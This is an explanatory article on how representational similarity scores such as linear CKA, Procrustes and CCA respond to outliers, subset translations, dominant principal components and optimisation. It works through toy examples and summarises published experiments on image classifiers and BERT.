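# How representational similarity scores for neural networks can be manipulated and fooled

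## What does a similarity score compare, and what counts as fooling it?

A representational similarity score is a number that summarises how alike two neural networks are internally. A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a series of layers made up of neurons, and each neuron produces one number per input, called its activation. A layer's representation of a set of inputs consists of its neurons' activations for those inputs. Researchers compare representations because two networks can compute the same answers in different ways, and these differences are hard to see from the networks' weights. Neuroscientists make the same kind of comparison between brain regions, or between a brain and a model.

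Most of these scores run from 0 to 1. The best known in machine learning is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed for comparing networks. Its simplest version, linear CKA, soon became the field's usual choice. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) then showed that researchers can greatly raise or lower a CKA score with almost no change in how the network performs its task.

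### From activations to a Gram matrix

For n inputs and a layer with p neurons, the activation matrix X has one row per input and one column per neuron. Researchers first centre X by subtracting each column's mean, so that every neuron averages zero over the inputs. As a result, adding the same offset to every row of X doesn't change the score.

Comparing two layers neuron by neuron rarely works. The layers may differ in width, and even when two networks have the same design, the seventeenth neuron in one need not correspond to the seventeenth in the other. Kornblith and colleagues therefore compare pairs of inputs within each layer, then compare the resulting tables between layers. Each table is a Gram matrix, XX^T, with one row and one column for each of the n inputs. The entry for inputs i and j is the inner product of their representations, which is the sum of the products of their matching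 activations. It is positive when the two inputs lie on the same side of the centre and negative when they lie on opposite sides. If two layers receive the same inputs, their tables are the same size, even if one layer has 64 neurons and the other has 4,000.

### Linear CKA on four inputs

Linear CKA is the normalised overlap of two such tables. Multiply the two Gram matrices entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the size of each table. Size here means the Frobenius norm, written ||·||_F: the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An identity in Kornblith and colleagues gives the same result from smaller matrices:

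CKA(X, Y) = ||Y^T X||_F^2 / (||X^T X||_F ||Y^T Y||_F)

Here X and Y are the centred activation matrices of two layers for the same inputs. Suppose there are four inputs and each layer has two neurons.

| Input | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| b | (1, −2) | (3, −2) |
| c | (−1, 2) | (−3, 2) |
| d | (−1, −2) | (−3, −2) |

Every column already sums to zero. The points of X form an upright rectangle, and Y is the same rectangle stretched threefold along the first neuron's axis. X^T X has 4 and 16 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √(16 + 256) ≈ 16.49. Y^T Y has 36 and 16, with norm √(1296 + 256) ≈ 39.40. Y^T X has 12 and 16, and its squared norm is 144 + 256 = 400. The score is 400 / (16.49 × 39.40), or about 0.62.

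The score is 0.38 below 1 because the Gram matrices differ. Inputs a and b have an inner product of 1 − 4 = −3 in X but 9 − 4 = 5 in Y, so they lie on opposite sides in X and on the same side in Y.

Rotating Y, reflecting it, or multiplying all of it by ten would leave the score at 0.62, because rotations and reflections preserve every inner product and a uniform scale factor cancels in the division. But CKA usually changes under a general invertible linear map, such as stretching one neuron and not the other. An invertible linear map is any remixing of the neurons that a second remixing can reverse.

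### Why CKA changes under a stretch

This choice was deliberate, but there is a decent argument against it. If a layer's activations become XA instead of X, multiplying the next layer's weights by the inverse of A leaves that layer's output unchanged. Raghu and colleagues had argued in 2017 that a similarity measure should therefore ignore invertible linear maps.

Kornblith and colleagues argued that a similarity measure should not ignore all invertible linear maps. Their main objection is a theorem showing that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and the representations have full rank, such a map can turn any one of them into any other. A measure that ignores these maps therefore gives them all the same score. Wide layers in image networks often meet that condition. They also argued that scale matters in training, since gradient descent (the standard training procedure)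 learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most. Networks trained from different random starting weights also tend to share their largest directions of variation, so scale carries information worth keeping.

They also trained ten image classifiers of the same ten-layer design on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and checked whether each layer's closest match in another network was the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for methods based on canonical correlation. The gap largely disappeared on Transformers, the design behind modern language models. This is good evidence that CKA can recognise corresponding layers in similar networks, but the experiment did not test whether the score tracks what a network computes, and most of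 the later problems concern that question.

### The other measures

Several other scores appear alongside CKA in the literature. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, survey more than thirty, of which these matter most here:

- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. As Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe it, a researcher tabulates the distances between the responses to every pair of inputs in each system, then compares the two tables, typically by correlation.
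- Procrustes similarity measures how well one representation fits another after the best rotation or reflection. The angular version expresses the remaining mismatch as an angle.
- Normalized Bures similarity (NBS) is the cosine of that angle, as Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, note.
- Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sums of neurons in each layer that correlate most strongly with each other, and averages the correlations. A variant called SVCCA first drops directions with little variance, and another called PWCCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the activity.
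- Linear regression predicts the neurons of one layer from weighted sums of the neurons of the other. The score, R², is the share of variance that the prediction explains, and it can differ between the two directions.
- The mutual nearest-neighbour score (mKNN) lists each input's k nearest neighbours in both representations and reports the average share they have in common. Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that it climbs to 1 trivially as k approaches the size of the whole input set.

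The rectangle and its stretched copy give a different result on nearly every one of them.

| Measure | Score of X against Y |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1 |
| Linear regression, R² | 1 |
| NBS | 0.87 |
| Linear CKA | 0.62 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance and Pearson correlation | 0.04 |
| mKNN, k = 1 | 0 |

The stretch does not affect CCA or regression scores. The neighbour score drops to zero because input a's closest neighbour is c in X but b in Y, and the same swap happens for the other three inputs. Four points are an extreme case, but the measures do disagree, and they can also disagree in the opposite direction. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a nonlinear change to all distances that keeps their order, which leaves every neighbour set unchanged but can still lower CKA. A sentence like "the two networks are 0.6 similar" is therefore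 incomplete without the name of the measure.

### What researchers infer from a score

A high score between two networks usually supports the claim that they have learned similar features. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) found that mKNN scores rise as models become more capable, and took this as evidence that models are converging on a shared representation of the world.

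Within one network, a high score between distant layers suggests that the layers in between add little. Kornblith and colleagues drew this inference for a very deep classifier in which more than half the layers resembled the last one. To check it, they trained a simple classifier on each layer and found that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) makes a similar inference from high CKA between late layers, but notes that similar geometry does not make one layer a copy of another.

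Researchers use low scores to support claims that representations differ. Davari and colleagues list several such claims, including that vision transformers and convolutional networks (two designs for image recognition) organise their layers differently, and that the deeper layers are mainly responsible when a network forgets an old task while learning a new one.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proved that linear CKA equals a normalised average agreement between linear readouts. A readout here is the weighted sum of a layer's neurons that best fits a set of target values, one for each input, with a penalty on large weights. The agreement between the two layers' readouts is averaged over random targets. The score is therefore relevant to what a following layer could easily extract. But the average covers all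 targets evenly, and a trained network needs only a few of them, so two layers can agree on most readouts and differ on one the network needs, or the reverse.

### Why a later layer can undo the difference

A layer affects the output only through the layers after it. The simplest case is a network with two layers and no nonlinearity, which *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses in full. Its output for an input x is W2 W1 x, where W1 and W2 are the weight matrices. If we replace W1 with QW1 and W2 with W2 Q^(-1), for any invertible Q, the two changes cancel. The hidden representation changes, but the output stays the same for every x.

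The stretched rectangle is an example of this. The first layer triples one neuron's activations and the second divides its weights on that neuron by three, so the two networks give the same output for every input, yet the CKA between them is 0.62. The same rescaling works in networks with ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero can also have any activations without affecting the output, but those activations still count towards the score.

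Conversely, changing only the second layer changes the outputs but leaves the hidden representations unchanged.

### Three kinds of failure

"Fooling" a score can mean several things, and the evidence for each is different.

Sometimes the score is low even though the networks do the same thing. The rectangle is a toy example. Davari and colleagues found a much more drastic one, in which shifting the representations of some inputs moves CKA towards zero while a linear classifier can still classify them. It is debatable whether CKA has failed here, because the geometry did change and CKA reflects that. The mistake is to take the low score as evidence that the networks work differently.

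Networks can also score high without being alike in any useful sense. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier with one trained on random labels and one that had not been trained at all. The early layers had relatively high similarity scores, even though their visual filters looked drastically different. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side, reporting that as representational similarity approaches 1, so does the probability that two models have nearly equal accuracy. However, that result uses the paper's own definition of similarity and concerns scores close to the maximum, so it does not support the same conclusion for a CKA of 0.9. In the same experiments, many pairs of models had high functional similarity but low representational similarity.

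The remaining possibility is that someone has optimised the score. Most of these measures are differentiable, so a computer can work out which small change to the activations or weights would raise the score, make that change, and repeat. Cloos and colleagues started from random noise and drove its similarity to brain recordings close to 1. Davari and colleagues adjusted a trained network's weights until its layers showed a pattern of CKA values they had chosen. Optimisation can make a score misleadingly low or high, so the result may look just like the other failures. But once a procedure has selected for a high score, that score is little evidence of anything else. Mismatches between score and function, by contrast, can arise in networks that nobody has tampered with.

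### What "same function" can mean

All of this depends on the claim that two networks do the same thing, which the experiments establish in different senses.

The weakest sense is equal accuracy. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on a fifth of all inputs if they never err on the same input. A stronger sense is equal outputs on a particular dataset, meaning the same predicted labels or, more strictly, the same numerical score for every class. Klabunde and colleagues warn that such agreement may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that differences tend to appear on unfamiliar inputs. The strongest sense is equal outputs on every possible input. No finite test can establish this, so it takes an algebraic argument like the cancelling Q above.

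Braun and colleagues provide examples at several of these levels, using a network trained on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. In one experiment, they rearranged the hidden representations of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants while requiring every predicted label on the training set to stay the same. This guarantees equal labels only on the training data. In another, they rescaled neurons, duplicated them, or added neurons with no outgoing weights, all of which preserve the output exactly for every input. They also changed the weights along input directions that the data never use, such as a pixel that is black in every image. The outputs on the data stayed the same, but adding noise to the inputs raised the test error.

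The optimised networks of Davari and colleagues belong nearer the weak end. The training objective penalised outputs that differed from the original network's, and the researchers monitored accuracy during training. This is evidence that the altered and original networks have nearly equal accuracy and similar outputs on data like the test set, but it doesn't show how the altered networks would behave on unfamiliar inputs.

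## How can moving a few points drive a score towards zero?

An easy way to lower a CKA score is to shift some of the points in a representation by the same vector and leave the rest in place. Davari and colleagues call this a subset translation. They proved that linear CKA approaches a limit as the shift grows. This limit is often close to zero, even though each group of points keeps its internal shape.

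### One corner of a rectangle

The rectangle X from the earlier example has corners a = (1, 2), b = (1, −2), c = (−1, 2) and d = (−1, −2). If we copy X and move only corner a by 10 units along the first axis, linear CKA between the original and the copy falls from 1 to 0.50. As a moves farther in that direction, the score levels off near 0.40. Moving a far along the second axis instead gives the same limit.

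Centring causes this. Moving a by a distance t raises the average of that column by t/4. Centring subtracts the average, so a ends up shifted by 3t/4 and b, c and d by −t/4 each. When t is large, these shifts are much larger than the original coordinates, and the copy's Gram matrix is roughly t² times the table of pairwise products of 3/4, −1/4, −1/4 and −1/4. In that table, the entry for a with itself is 9/16, the entry for a with any other corner is −3/16, and every entry among b, c and d is 1/16.

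In that table, b, c and d are indistinguishable, and all three lie opposite a. They haven't moved relative to one another, but the differences between them are now too small to affect the score.

### The theorem and its derivation

Let X be a centred activation matrix with n rows. A group S, with share ρ of the points, stays put, and the rest move a distance t along a direction v of length 1. As t grows without limit, linear CKA between X and the moved copy tends to

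ρ/(1 − ρ) × ||m_S||² / E||x||² × √PR

Here m_S is the mean of the points that stayed, and E||x||² is the average squared norm of all the original points. Their ratio, called the norm ratio below, compares how far the group's mean lies from the centre with how far individual points do. PR, the participation ratio, estimates how many directions carry the variance. It equals (Σλ)² / Σλ², where λ1, λ2 and so on are the variances along the principal components (the directions in activation space, ranked by variance). It is 1 when all the variance lies along one direction, and p when p directions share it equally.

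The proof in Davari and colleagues expands every inner product, but a shorter route gives the same formula:

1. Give each moved point the number ρ and each unmoved point the number −(1 − ρ). This list, z, is the centred indicator of who moved. In the centred copy, point i has shifted by t × z_i along v.
2. The copy's Gram matrix is t² zz^T plus terms that grow no faster than t. For large t only the first part matters, and the normalisation in CKA cancels the t². The direction v has dropped out.
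3. The score therefore tends to ||X^T z||² / (||XX^T||_F × ||z||²). This measures how strongly the original representation varies along the split between moved and unmoved points, and nothing else.
4. Because X is centred, the sum of the moved points is minus the sum of the unmoved ones. So X^T z equals −nρ m_S, while ||z||² equals nρ(1 − ρ). Dividing ||X^T z||² by ||z||² leaves n × ρ/(1 − ρ) × ||m_S||².
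5. The remaining factor, ||XX^T||_F, is n√(Σλ²). The λ's add up to E||x||², so this equals n × E||x||² / √PR, and the formula follows.

After centring, moving one group by a vector is the same as moving all the other points by the opposite vector, so either group can serve as S. For a single outlier, we can let S be the outlier alone. In the rectangle, ρ is then 1/4, the norm ratio is 5/5 = 1, and PR is 25/17. The formula gives 1/3 × 1 × 1.21 ≈ 0.40, as before.

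### What the limit depends on

The next table puts some numbers into the formula for 10,000 inputs. These are illustrations, not measurements from a network.

| What moves | ρ | Norm ratio | PR | Limit of linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point at a typical distance from the centre | 0.0001 | 1 | 25 | 0.0005 |
| A random half of the points | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 25 | 0.0005 |
| One class in ten, with a distant mean | 0.1 | 0.5 | 25 | 0.28 |
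| One class in ten, with a mean near the centre | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25 | 0.06 |
| One of two equal, very tight clusters | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(For the last three rows, ρ is the share of the group that moves, which the swap allows.)

The first row is the outlier corollary of Davari and colleagues, which shows that two representations can agree on 9,999 of 10,000 inputs and still have a CKA score of practically zero. Earlier researchers had noticed in practice that CKA is sensitive to outliers, and the corollary explains why.

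The number of points moved matters less than one might expect. Moving a random half of the points lowers the score as much as moving a single point, because the mean of a random half lies very near the overall centre, so the original representation hardly varies along the split between the moved points and the rest. Moving a whole class leaves some of the score intact, because classifiers pull classes apart, so the original already varies along the split between that class and the rest.

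The score does not change in the last row. The original consists almost entirely of the split between two clusters, so pushing them further apart only scales the representation up. Kornblith and colleagues give a formula in which linear CKA adds up the squared overlaps between the principal components of the two representations, weighting each overlap by the variance those components carry. The moved copy ends up with one important component, the split, so the limit is high only if the split is also a major component of the original.

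So subset translation doesn't always lower CKA. Davari and colleagues expect the factors other than ρ/(1 − ρ) to be small in practice, partly because weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, keeps representations small. Both the group's mean and the individual points should then have small norms. The weight decay argument is weak, because shrinking the whole representation shrinks both norms by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. This weakness matters a lot when the group is a whole class, but hardly at all when it is a single outlier. With PR at 25, the norm ratio for an outlier would have to be about 1,000 to keep the limit at 0.5.

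The derivation also applies to disturbances other than shifts, as long as they add a large enough table to the Gram matrix. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a similar result for strong random noise that is irrelevant to the task. The score between otherwise identical representations then falls to at most the order of √(k/P), where P is the number of inputs and k is the number of dimensions in the original representation. With 25 equally important dimensions and 10,000 inputs, that is about 0.05. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) reports that duplicating features can reduce CKA to zero. Copying one neuron many times multiplies its contribution to every inner product, even when the network's output stays the same.

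### How far the points have to go

The theorem describes the limit as the points move infinitely far, but a real network can only move them a finite distance. We can roughly estimate the distance t needed to lower the score substantially by finding when the added matrix, t² zz^T, is as large as the original Gram matrix. This happens when t is about the typical distance of a point from the centre, divided by √(ρ(1 − ρ)√PR). At that distance, the score has dropped to about 0.7.

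With the numbers in the table, one class in ten needs to move only about 1.5 times the typical distance. One point in 10,000 needs to move about 45 times the typical distance, and roughly 140 times to bring the score down to 0.1. The two cases are therefore much less alike than the theorem suggests, because a class can lower the score a lot with a fairly ordinary move, while a single point has to be an extreme outlier.

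### When the next layer can ignore the move

A low score is misleading only if the change doesn't matter to the rest of the network. Davari and colleagues show that points can move without affecting classification. Suppose a flat boundary separates two groups of points. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum w·x for each point x and checks which side of a threshold it falls on. If a point moves by tv, where v is orthogonal to w, then w·(x + tv) = w·x, so the point stays the same distance from the boundary however far it moves. The margin, the empty space between the boundary and the nearest points, also stays the same. But the limit of CKA doesn't depend on v, so the score falls just as before.

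They argue that two representations with the same boundaries and margins are similar in a way that matters, because large margins are associated with good performance on new data. This seems right for a layer that only feeds a linear classifier.

The condition is similar for hidden layers. Each neuron in the next layer computes its own weighted sum of the current layer's activations, and the move changes none of those sums if v is orthogonal to all the weight vectors. Whether such a direction exists depends on the widths of the layers. An output layer of ten neurons that takes input from a layer of 64 leaves at least 54 dimensions free. If the next layer is at least as wide as the current one and its weights have full rank, there is no free direction, and the move changes at least one of the sums. The argument also runs into trouble in networks that normalise each input's activations before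 the next layer, since a huge activation in one of these free directions would shrink all the others.

The network also has to produce the shift. CKA ignores rotations, so we can picture v as the axis of one neuron. That neuron must be strongly active on the chosen inputs, inactive on the others, and have no effect on later layers. Such a neuron is easy to imagine when the chosen inputs are a class, because late layers often contain neurons that respond to one class. It is harder to imagine for one arbitrary photograph out of 10,000, although a network that has memorised its training data might have one.

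### Two cubes

Davari and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data. They sampled 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and another 10,000 from a similar cube centred 1.1 units away along the first axis, so that the two did not overlap. Then they moved the second cube in a random direction, by distances up to 50, and compared each result with the original arrangement. Linear CKA quickly dropped below 0.2, even though the points in each cube kept their positions relative to one another and the cubes were still separate.

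The theorem predicts this fairly well. Each cube's mean lies 0.55 from the overall centre, the average squared norm is about 83.6 and the participation ratio is about 987, so the predicted limit is 0.11. For finite distances, calculating linear CKA from its definition gives about 0.47 after a move of 5 units, 0.22 after 10 and 0.12 after 50.

The paper calls it surprising that such small distances are enough. Whether 10 units is small depends on the comparison. It is less than the distance between two typical points in the same cube, which is about 13 because small differences add up over 1,000 dimensions. But it is nine times the original distance between the cubes' centres. In the original arrangement, the gap between the cubes accounts for less than half a percent of the total variance, so the Gram matrix is close to that of a single cloud. After the move there are two distant clouds,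 so the low score does reflect a real change in the geometry.

### A class and a single image

The second experiment used a nine-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Davari and colleagues took the representations of 10,000 training images at the last layer before the output. They fitted a support vector machine, which draws wide-margin boundaries between classes, and it classified about 91% of the images correctly. Then they moved the points of one class at a time in a direction that crossed none of these boundaries, and averaged the CKA scores over the classes.

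The scores quickly dropped to about zero, although a single linear classifier could still classify both the original and the moved representations with more than 90% accuracy. According to the formula, moving a tenth of the points can bring the limit that low only if the class means are fairly close to the centre compared with how far individual points are from it. The fourth row of the table therefore probably matches this network better than the third.

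They also moved single images, one at a time, and averaged the results over ten images. Linear CKA again fell to low values, but the image had to move much further, with distances of up to 5,000 in this experiment compared with 50 for the cubes. They describe the distance that a single point needs as relatively high, which fits the rough estimate above. They still think that a measure deserves some suspicion if one point among tens of thousands can overturn it. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, give this fragility as one reason to compare only the order of distances.

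In both experiments the researchers edited the activations by hand after the network had produced them. The results show how CKA responds to such a shift, but they don't show that training would create one. However, when the same group later retrained a network to change its CKA scores, a cluster of points from one class moved away from the rest, though the researchers hadn't asked for this.

### Does a different kernel help?

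The usual alternative to the inner product in CKA is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which measures the closeness of each pair of inputs as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between their representations. The value is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The bandwidth σ, which researchers usually set as a fraction of the median distance, controls how quickly the value falls.

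In the two-cube experiment, RBF CKA dropped much like linear CKA when the RBF bandwidth was the median distance or half of it. With a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median, moving the points had no effect.

Alvarez proved in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit* that RBF CKA converges to linear CKA as the bandwidth σ grows, with a difference that shrinks in proportion to 1/σ². The bandwidth needed for the two to agree closely depends on the data's eccentricity, the ratio of the largest distance between two points to the median distance. Outliers and separate clusters can raise the eccentricity, so the two versions may differ over a larger range of bandwidths for such data. In a 2026 follow-up, *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, Alvarez explains that the scores converge because the distances implied by the kernel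 become a rescaled copy of ordinary distances at large bandwidths.

The move barely affects the narrow kernel because the kernel's distances saturate. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis*, writes the squared distance implied by the kernel as 2 − 2k, where k is the kernel value for a pair of points. Once two points are several bandwidths apart, k is nearly 0 and the squared distance is nearly 2, so moving them further apart barely changes it.

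In the cubes, however, almost every pair was already that far apart. With a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, a typical pair gets a kernel value of exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004, while each point has a value of 1 with itself. The kernel table is then almost exactly the identity matrix, as it is for any other set of points that are all far apart relative to the bandwidth. The score probably stayed the same more because of this than because it detects that the cubes had kept their shape.

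Davari and colleagues make the related complaint that narrow bandwidths capture only very local and possibly trivial relationships. They cite the layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues, where RBF CKA found the right layer 80.6% of the time with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median, against 99.1% at 0.4 and 99.3% at 0.8. Even 80.6% is far better than regression or the methods based on canonical correlation achieved on the same test, so it is fair to call narrow bandwidths less informative, but not useless.

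How much of the theory carries over to RBF CKA is an open question. Davari and colleagues suggest that one could learn a change to the representations that acts as a translation in the kernel's implicit space, and that their results should then apply. I expect this to work only in part, because under Williams's formula the squared distance between any two points in that space is at most 2, which rules out an arbitrarily long translation. A single outlier is also less of a threat, because however far it moves, it can change only its own row and column of the kernel table, and no entry by more than 1, provided that the bandwidth stays the same. The two-cube test moved half the points, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a single outlier.

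### How much this counts against CKA

Davari and colleagues, who proved the theorem, don't reject CKA. An earlier version of their paper was titled *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity in Deep Learning*, but in the published version they write that it is "not our intention to cast doubts over linear CKA". They accept that many applications may never encounter some of the transformations they studied.

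The theorem is exact, but how often a low score misleads anyone is an empirical question that depends on how often real networks differ by a large shift of this kind. Davari and colleagues worry most about cases where a researcher doesn't know or control how a model was made, as with a downloaded pre-trained model.

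## How can a single direction decide the whole score?

A single direction with much more variance than the others can sharply lower a CKA score, just as a single distant point can. If two representations share such a direction, it can also keep the score near 1 when they have little else in common. Both effects of the direction come from how linear CKA weights each principal component.

### The score as a sum over components

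Each principal component of a layer gives every input one coordinate, which is the input's position along that direction. Take component i of X and component j of Y, and let r_ij be the correlation between their two lists of coordinates. If λ_i and μ_j are the variances along these components, the formula in Kornblith and colleagues becomes

CKA(X, Y) = Σ_ij λ_i μ_j r_ij² / (√Σ_i λ_i² × √Σ_j μ_j²)

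The sum runs over all pairs of components and weights each squared correlation by the product of the two components' variances. If the two layers have similar variances and their components match one to one, component i contributes about λ_i², so a component with ten times the variance of another counts a hundred times as much. Averaging the same squared correlations without the weights gives a version of CCA, which treats every component equally.

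*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) describes the extreme case, in which the first component's share of the variance approaches 100% in both layers and CKA becomes the squared correlation between the two first components. The score then depends on only one number per input in each layer, even if the layers have thousands of neurons.

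But a component can dominate with a much smaller share than that. Suppose one direction has variance v and 99 others have variance 1. When v is about 10, the large direction holds only 9% of the total variance but makes up half the sum of squared variances. In a layer with 768 directions, it needs only 3.5% of the total variance to make up half the sum.

### A stretched direction and a shared direction

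Two invented examples show the score failing in opposite directions.

In the first, a layer has 100 uncorrelated directions, each with variance 1. A copy of the layer stretches one of them tenfold, raising its variance to 100. Every direction still correlates perfectly with its counterpart. The stretched direction contributes 100 to the numerator and the other 99 contribute 1 each, for a total of 199. The denominator is √100 × √(100² + 99), or about 1,005. CKA therefore falls from 1 to about 0.20, and stretching the direction further lowers the score towards 0.10. As with the stretched rectangle, the next layer can undo the change, by dividing its weights on that direction by ten.

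In the second, two representations share one direction of variance 30, and each also has 99 directions of variance 1 that are unrelated to the other representation. Only the shared direction adds to CKA's numerator, which is 30² = 900. The denominator is 900 + 99 = 999, so CKA is about 0.90. NBS is the shared direction's fraction of the total variance, 30/129, or about 0.23.

| Measure | One of 100 directions stretched | One of 100 directions shared |
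|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| NBS | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Linear regression, R² | 1 | 0.23 |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1 | 0.01 |

(The second column assumes that unrelated directions have a correlation of exactly zero. With 10,000 inputs, chance correlations would leave CKA at 0.90 but raise NBS to about 0.30.)

CKA ranks the two pairs in the opposite order to the other three measures. Its score of 0.90 is still meaningful, because a later layer that used only the shared direction would get the same signal from both representations. But the representations don't match in any of the other 99 directions, so the score would not hold for a later layer that used those.

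### What it costs to lose a component

Cloos and colleagues derived how much each score falls when random noise of the same variance replaces one component, k. The argument for CKA is short:

1. The other components stay as they were, so each still contributes λ_i² to the numerator.
2. With many inputs, the noise hardly correlates with any original component, so component k contributes almost nothing.
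3. No variance has changed, so the denominator is still the sum of all the λ_i².

CKA therefore drops from 1 to about 1 − λ_k²/Σλ_i², and NBS drops to about 1 − λ_k/Σλ_i. The loss in CKA is proportional to the square of the component's variance, and the loss in NBS to the variance itself, because CKA adds up the squares of the singular values of X^T Y while NBS adds up the singular values themselves. These singular values measure how strongly the two representations vary together along matched directions.

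They tested these formulas on brain recordings from five studies of monkeys making decisions, reaching, and looking at objects and textures. In each dataset, they replaced one component at a time and recomputed the scores, which closely followed the predicted curves. The formulas should hold equally well for a layer of an artificial network, because the derivation relies only on the variances and a large number of inputs.

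If a component holds a share s of the variance, the loss in CKA is s² times the participation ratio, while the loss in NBS is s. CKA is therefore more sensitive than NBS to components whose share is above 1 divided by the participation ratio, and less sensitive to those with smaller shares. The next table gives values for a participation ratio of 10 and includes the angular Procrustes score, which Cloos and colleagues define as 1 − (2/π) × arccos(NBS).

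| Component's share of variance | Loss in CKA | Loss in NBS | Loss in angular Procrustes score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The angular score is very sensitive to changes in small components because the arccosine is very steep near 1. CKA barely changes, even when many small components do. In a layer with this participation ratio, noise could replace fifty components that each hold 1% of the variance, half of the total, and CKA would still be 0.95.

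Procrustes measures are often stricter for this reason. Cloos and colleagues found that, for one of their recordings, a high angular Procrustes score implied a high CKA score, but not the reverse. Harvey and colleagues proved that if the Procrustes distance between two suitably scaled representations is small, the average difference between their linear readouts must also be small.

This doesn't guarantee a high CKA, though. If a representation has equal variance in 10,000 directions and a copy multiplies the variance in one of them by 1,000, the NBS between the two is 0.96, but CKA is only 0.11. The two scaled Gram matrices differ little in absolute terms, but CKA divides by their norms, and the original's norm is tiny because its variance is spread over so many directions.

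### Deleting components from BERT

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) showed how much this can matter in a trained network in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They used BERT, a family of language models from 2018 that is small by today's standards. Their version has 12 layers of 768 neurons.

Researchers took a layer's representation of a set of sentences and deleted its principal components one by one, starting with the smallest. At each stage they measured the distance between the full representation and what was left. They also trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the remaining components to predict whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative.

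A deletion counted as detectable when the distance it produced exceeded the average distance between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. In the last layer, the probe was right 80% of the time before any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Measure | Share of components deleted when the change became detectable | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
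| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

For CKA, only about 23 of the 768 components remained when the distance passed the baseline. By then the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

The component form explains why. When directions are deleted, CKA between the full and the reduced representation is the square root of the share of *squared* variance that remains, while NBS is the square root of the share of variance that remains. In the example with one direction of variance 30 and 99 of variance 1, deleting all 99 small directions leaves CKA at 0.95 but lowers NBS to 0.48.

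The percentages in the table also depend on each measure's baseline, which is the distance it gives between random seeds. The larger this distance, the harder it is for a loss of information to exceed it. The test checks whether a loss of information looks larger than a change of seed, and CKA did badly at this, but it doesn't measure how far each raw score fell.

PWCCA looks best in the table but failed another test. Ding and colleagues compared every layer of one BERT model with every layer of another that had different starting weights, and averaged the results over five pairs of models. PWCCA placed the seventh layers of the two models further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of its own model. CKA distinguished the other model's seventh layer from the fourth and tenth layers of the same model. Procrustes did so only for layers about four or five steps apart.

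They then turned the deletion test into a larger benchmark. For ten BERT models with different seeds, they made 14 versions of a layer with different numbers of components deleted. They took the version with the highest probe accuracy as the reference and tested whether versions farther from it also differed more from it in accuracy. The rank correlation, averaged over five layers, was 0.87 for PWCCA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA. In a similar benchmark that varied layer depth instead, CKA had the highest correlation for the same probe task at 0.91, followed by Procrustes at 0.89 and PWCCA at 0.83.

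CKA did well when the representations differed in depth and worse when they differed in their low-variance components. Procrustes came close to the best measure in both cases. The exact figures come from one old family of models and one sentiment task, but CKA's weakness comes from its formula, so it should appear wherever a few components hold much of the variance.

Newer language models show some evidence of this. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) compared each layer with its neighbours and found that CKA largely followed the agreement between the layers' top three components. With the top ten components, the match disappeared. LLaMA2-7B-Chat was an exception on one dataset, where the top four gave the best match.

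The first component hardly changed from layer to layer, so the drops in CKA came mainly from the second and third. This fits the formula, since a large component that stays the same keeps the score high but doesn't make it change. "A single direction" is therefore sometimes an exaggeration, because a few directions can decide the score together.

### Does more variance mean more importance?

The natural defence of CKA is that directions with high variance deserve more weight. Kornblith and colleagues point out that a measure that ignores variance can't distinguish networks that match only in their large directions from networks that match only in their small ones. Separately trained networks also tend to share the large directions. In the 64-neuron layer just before the output, two CIFAR-10 classifiers shared about ten directions, the same as the number of classes. In these networks, the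 large directions seem to be the ones that encode the class.

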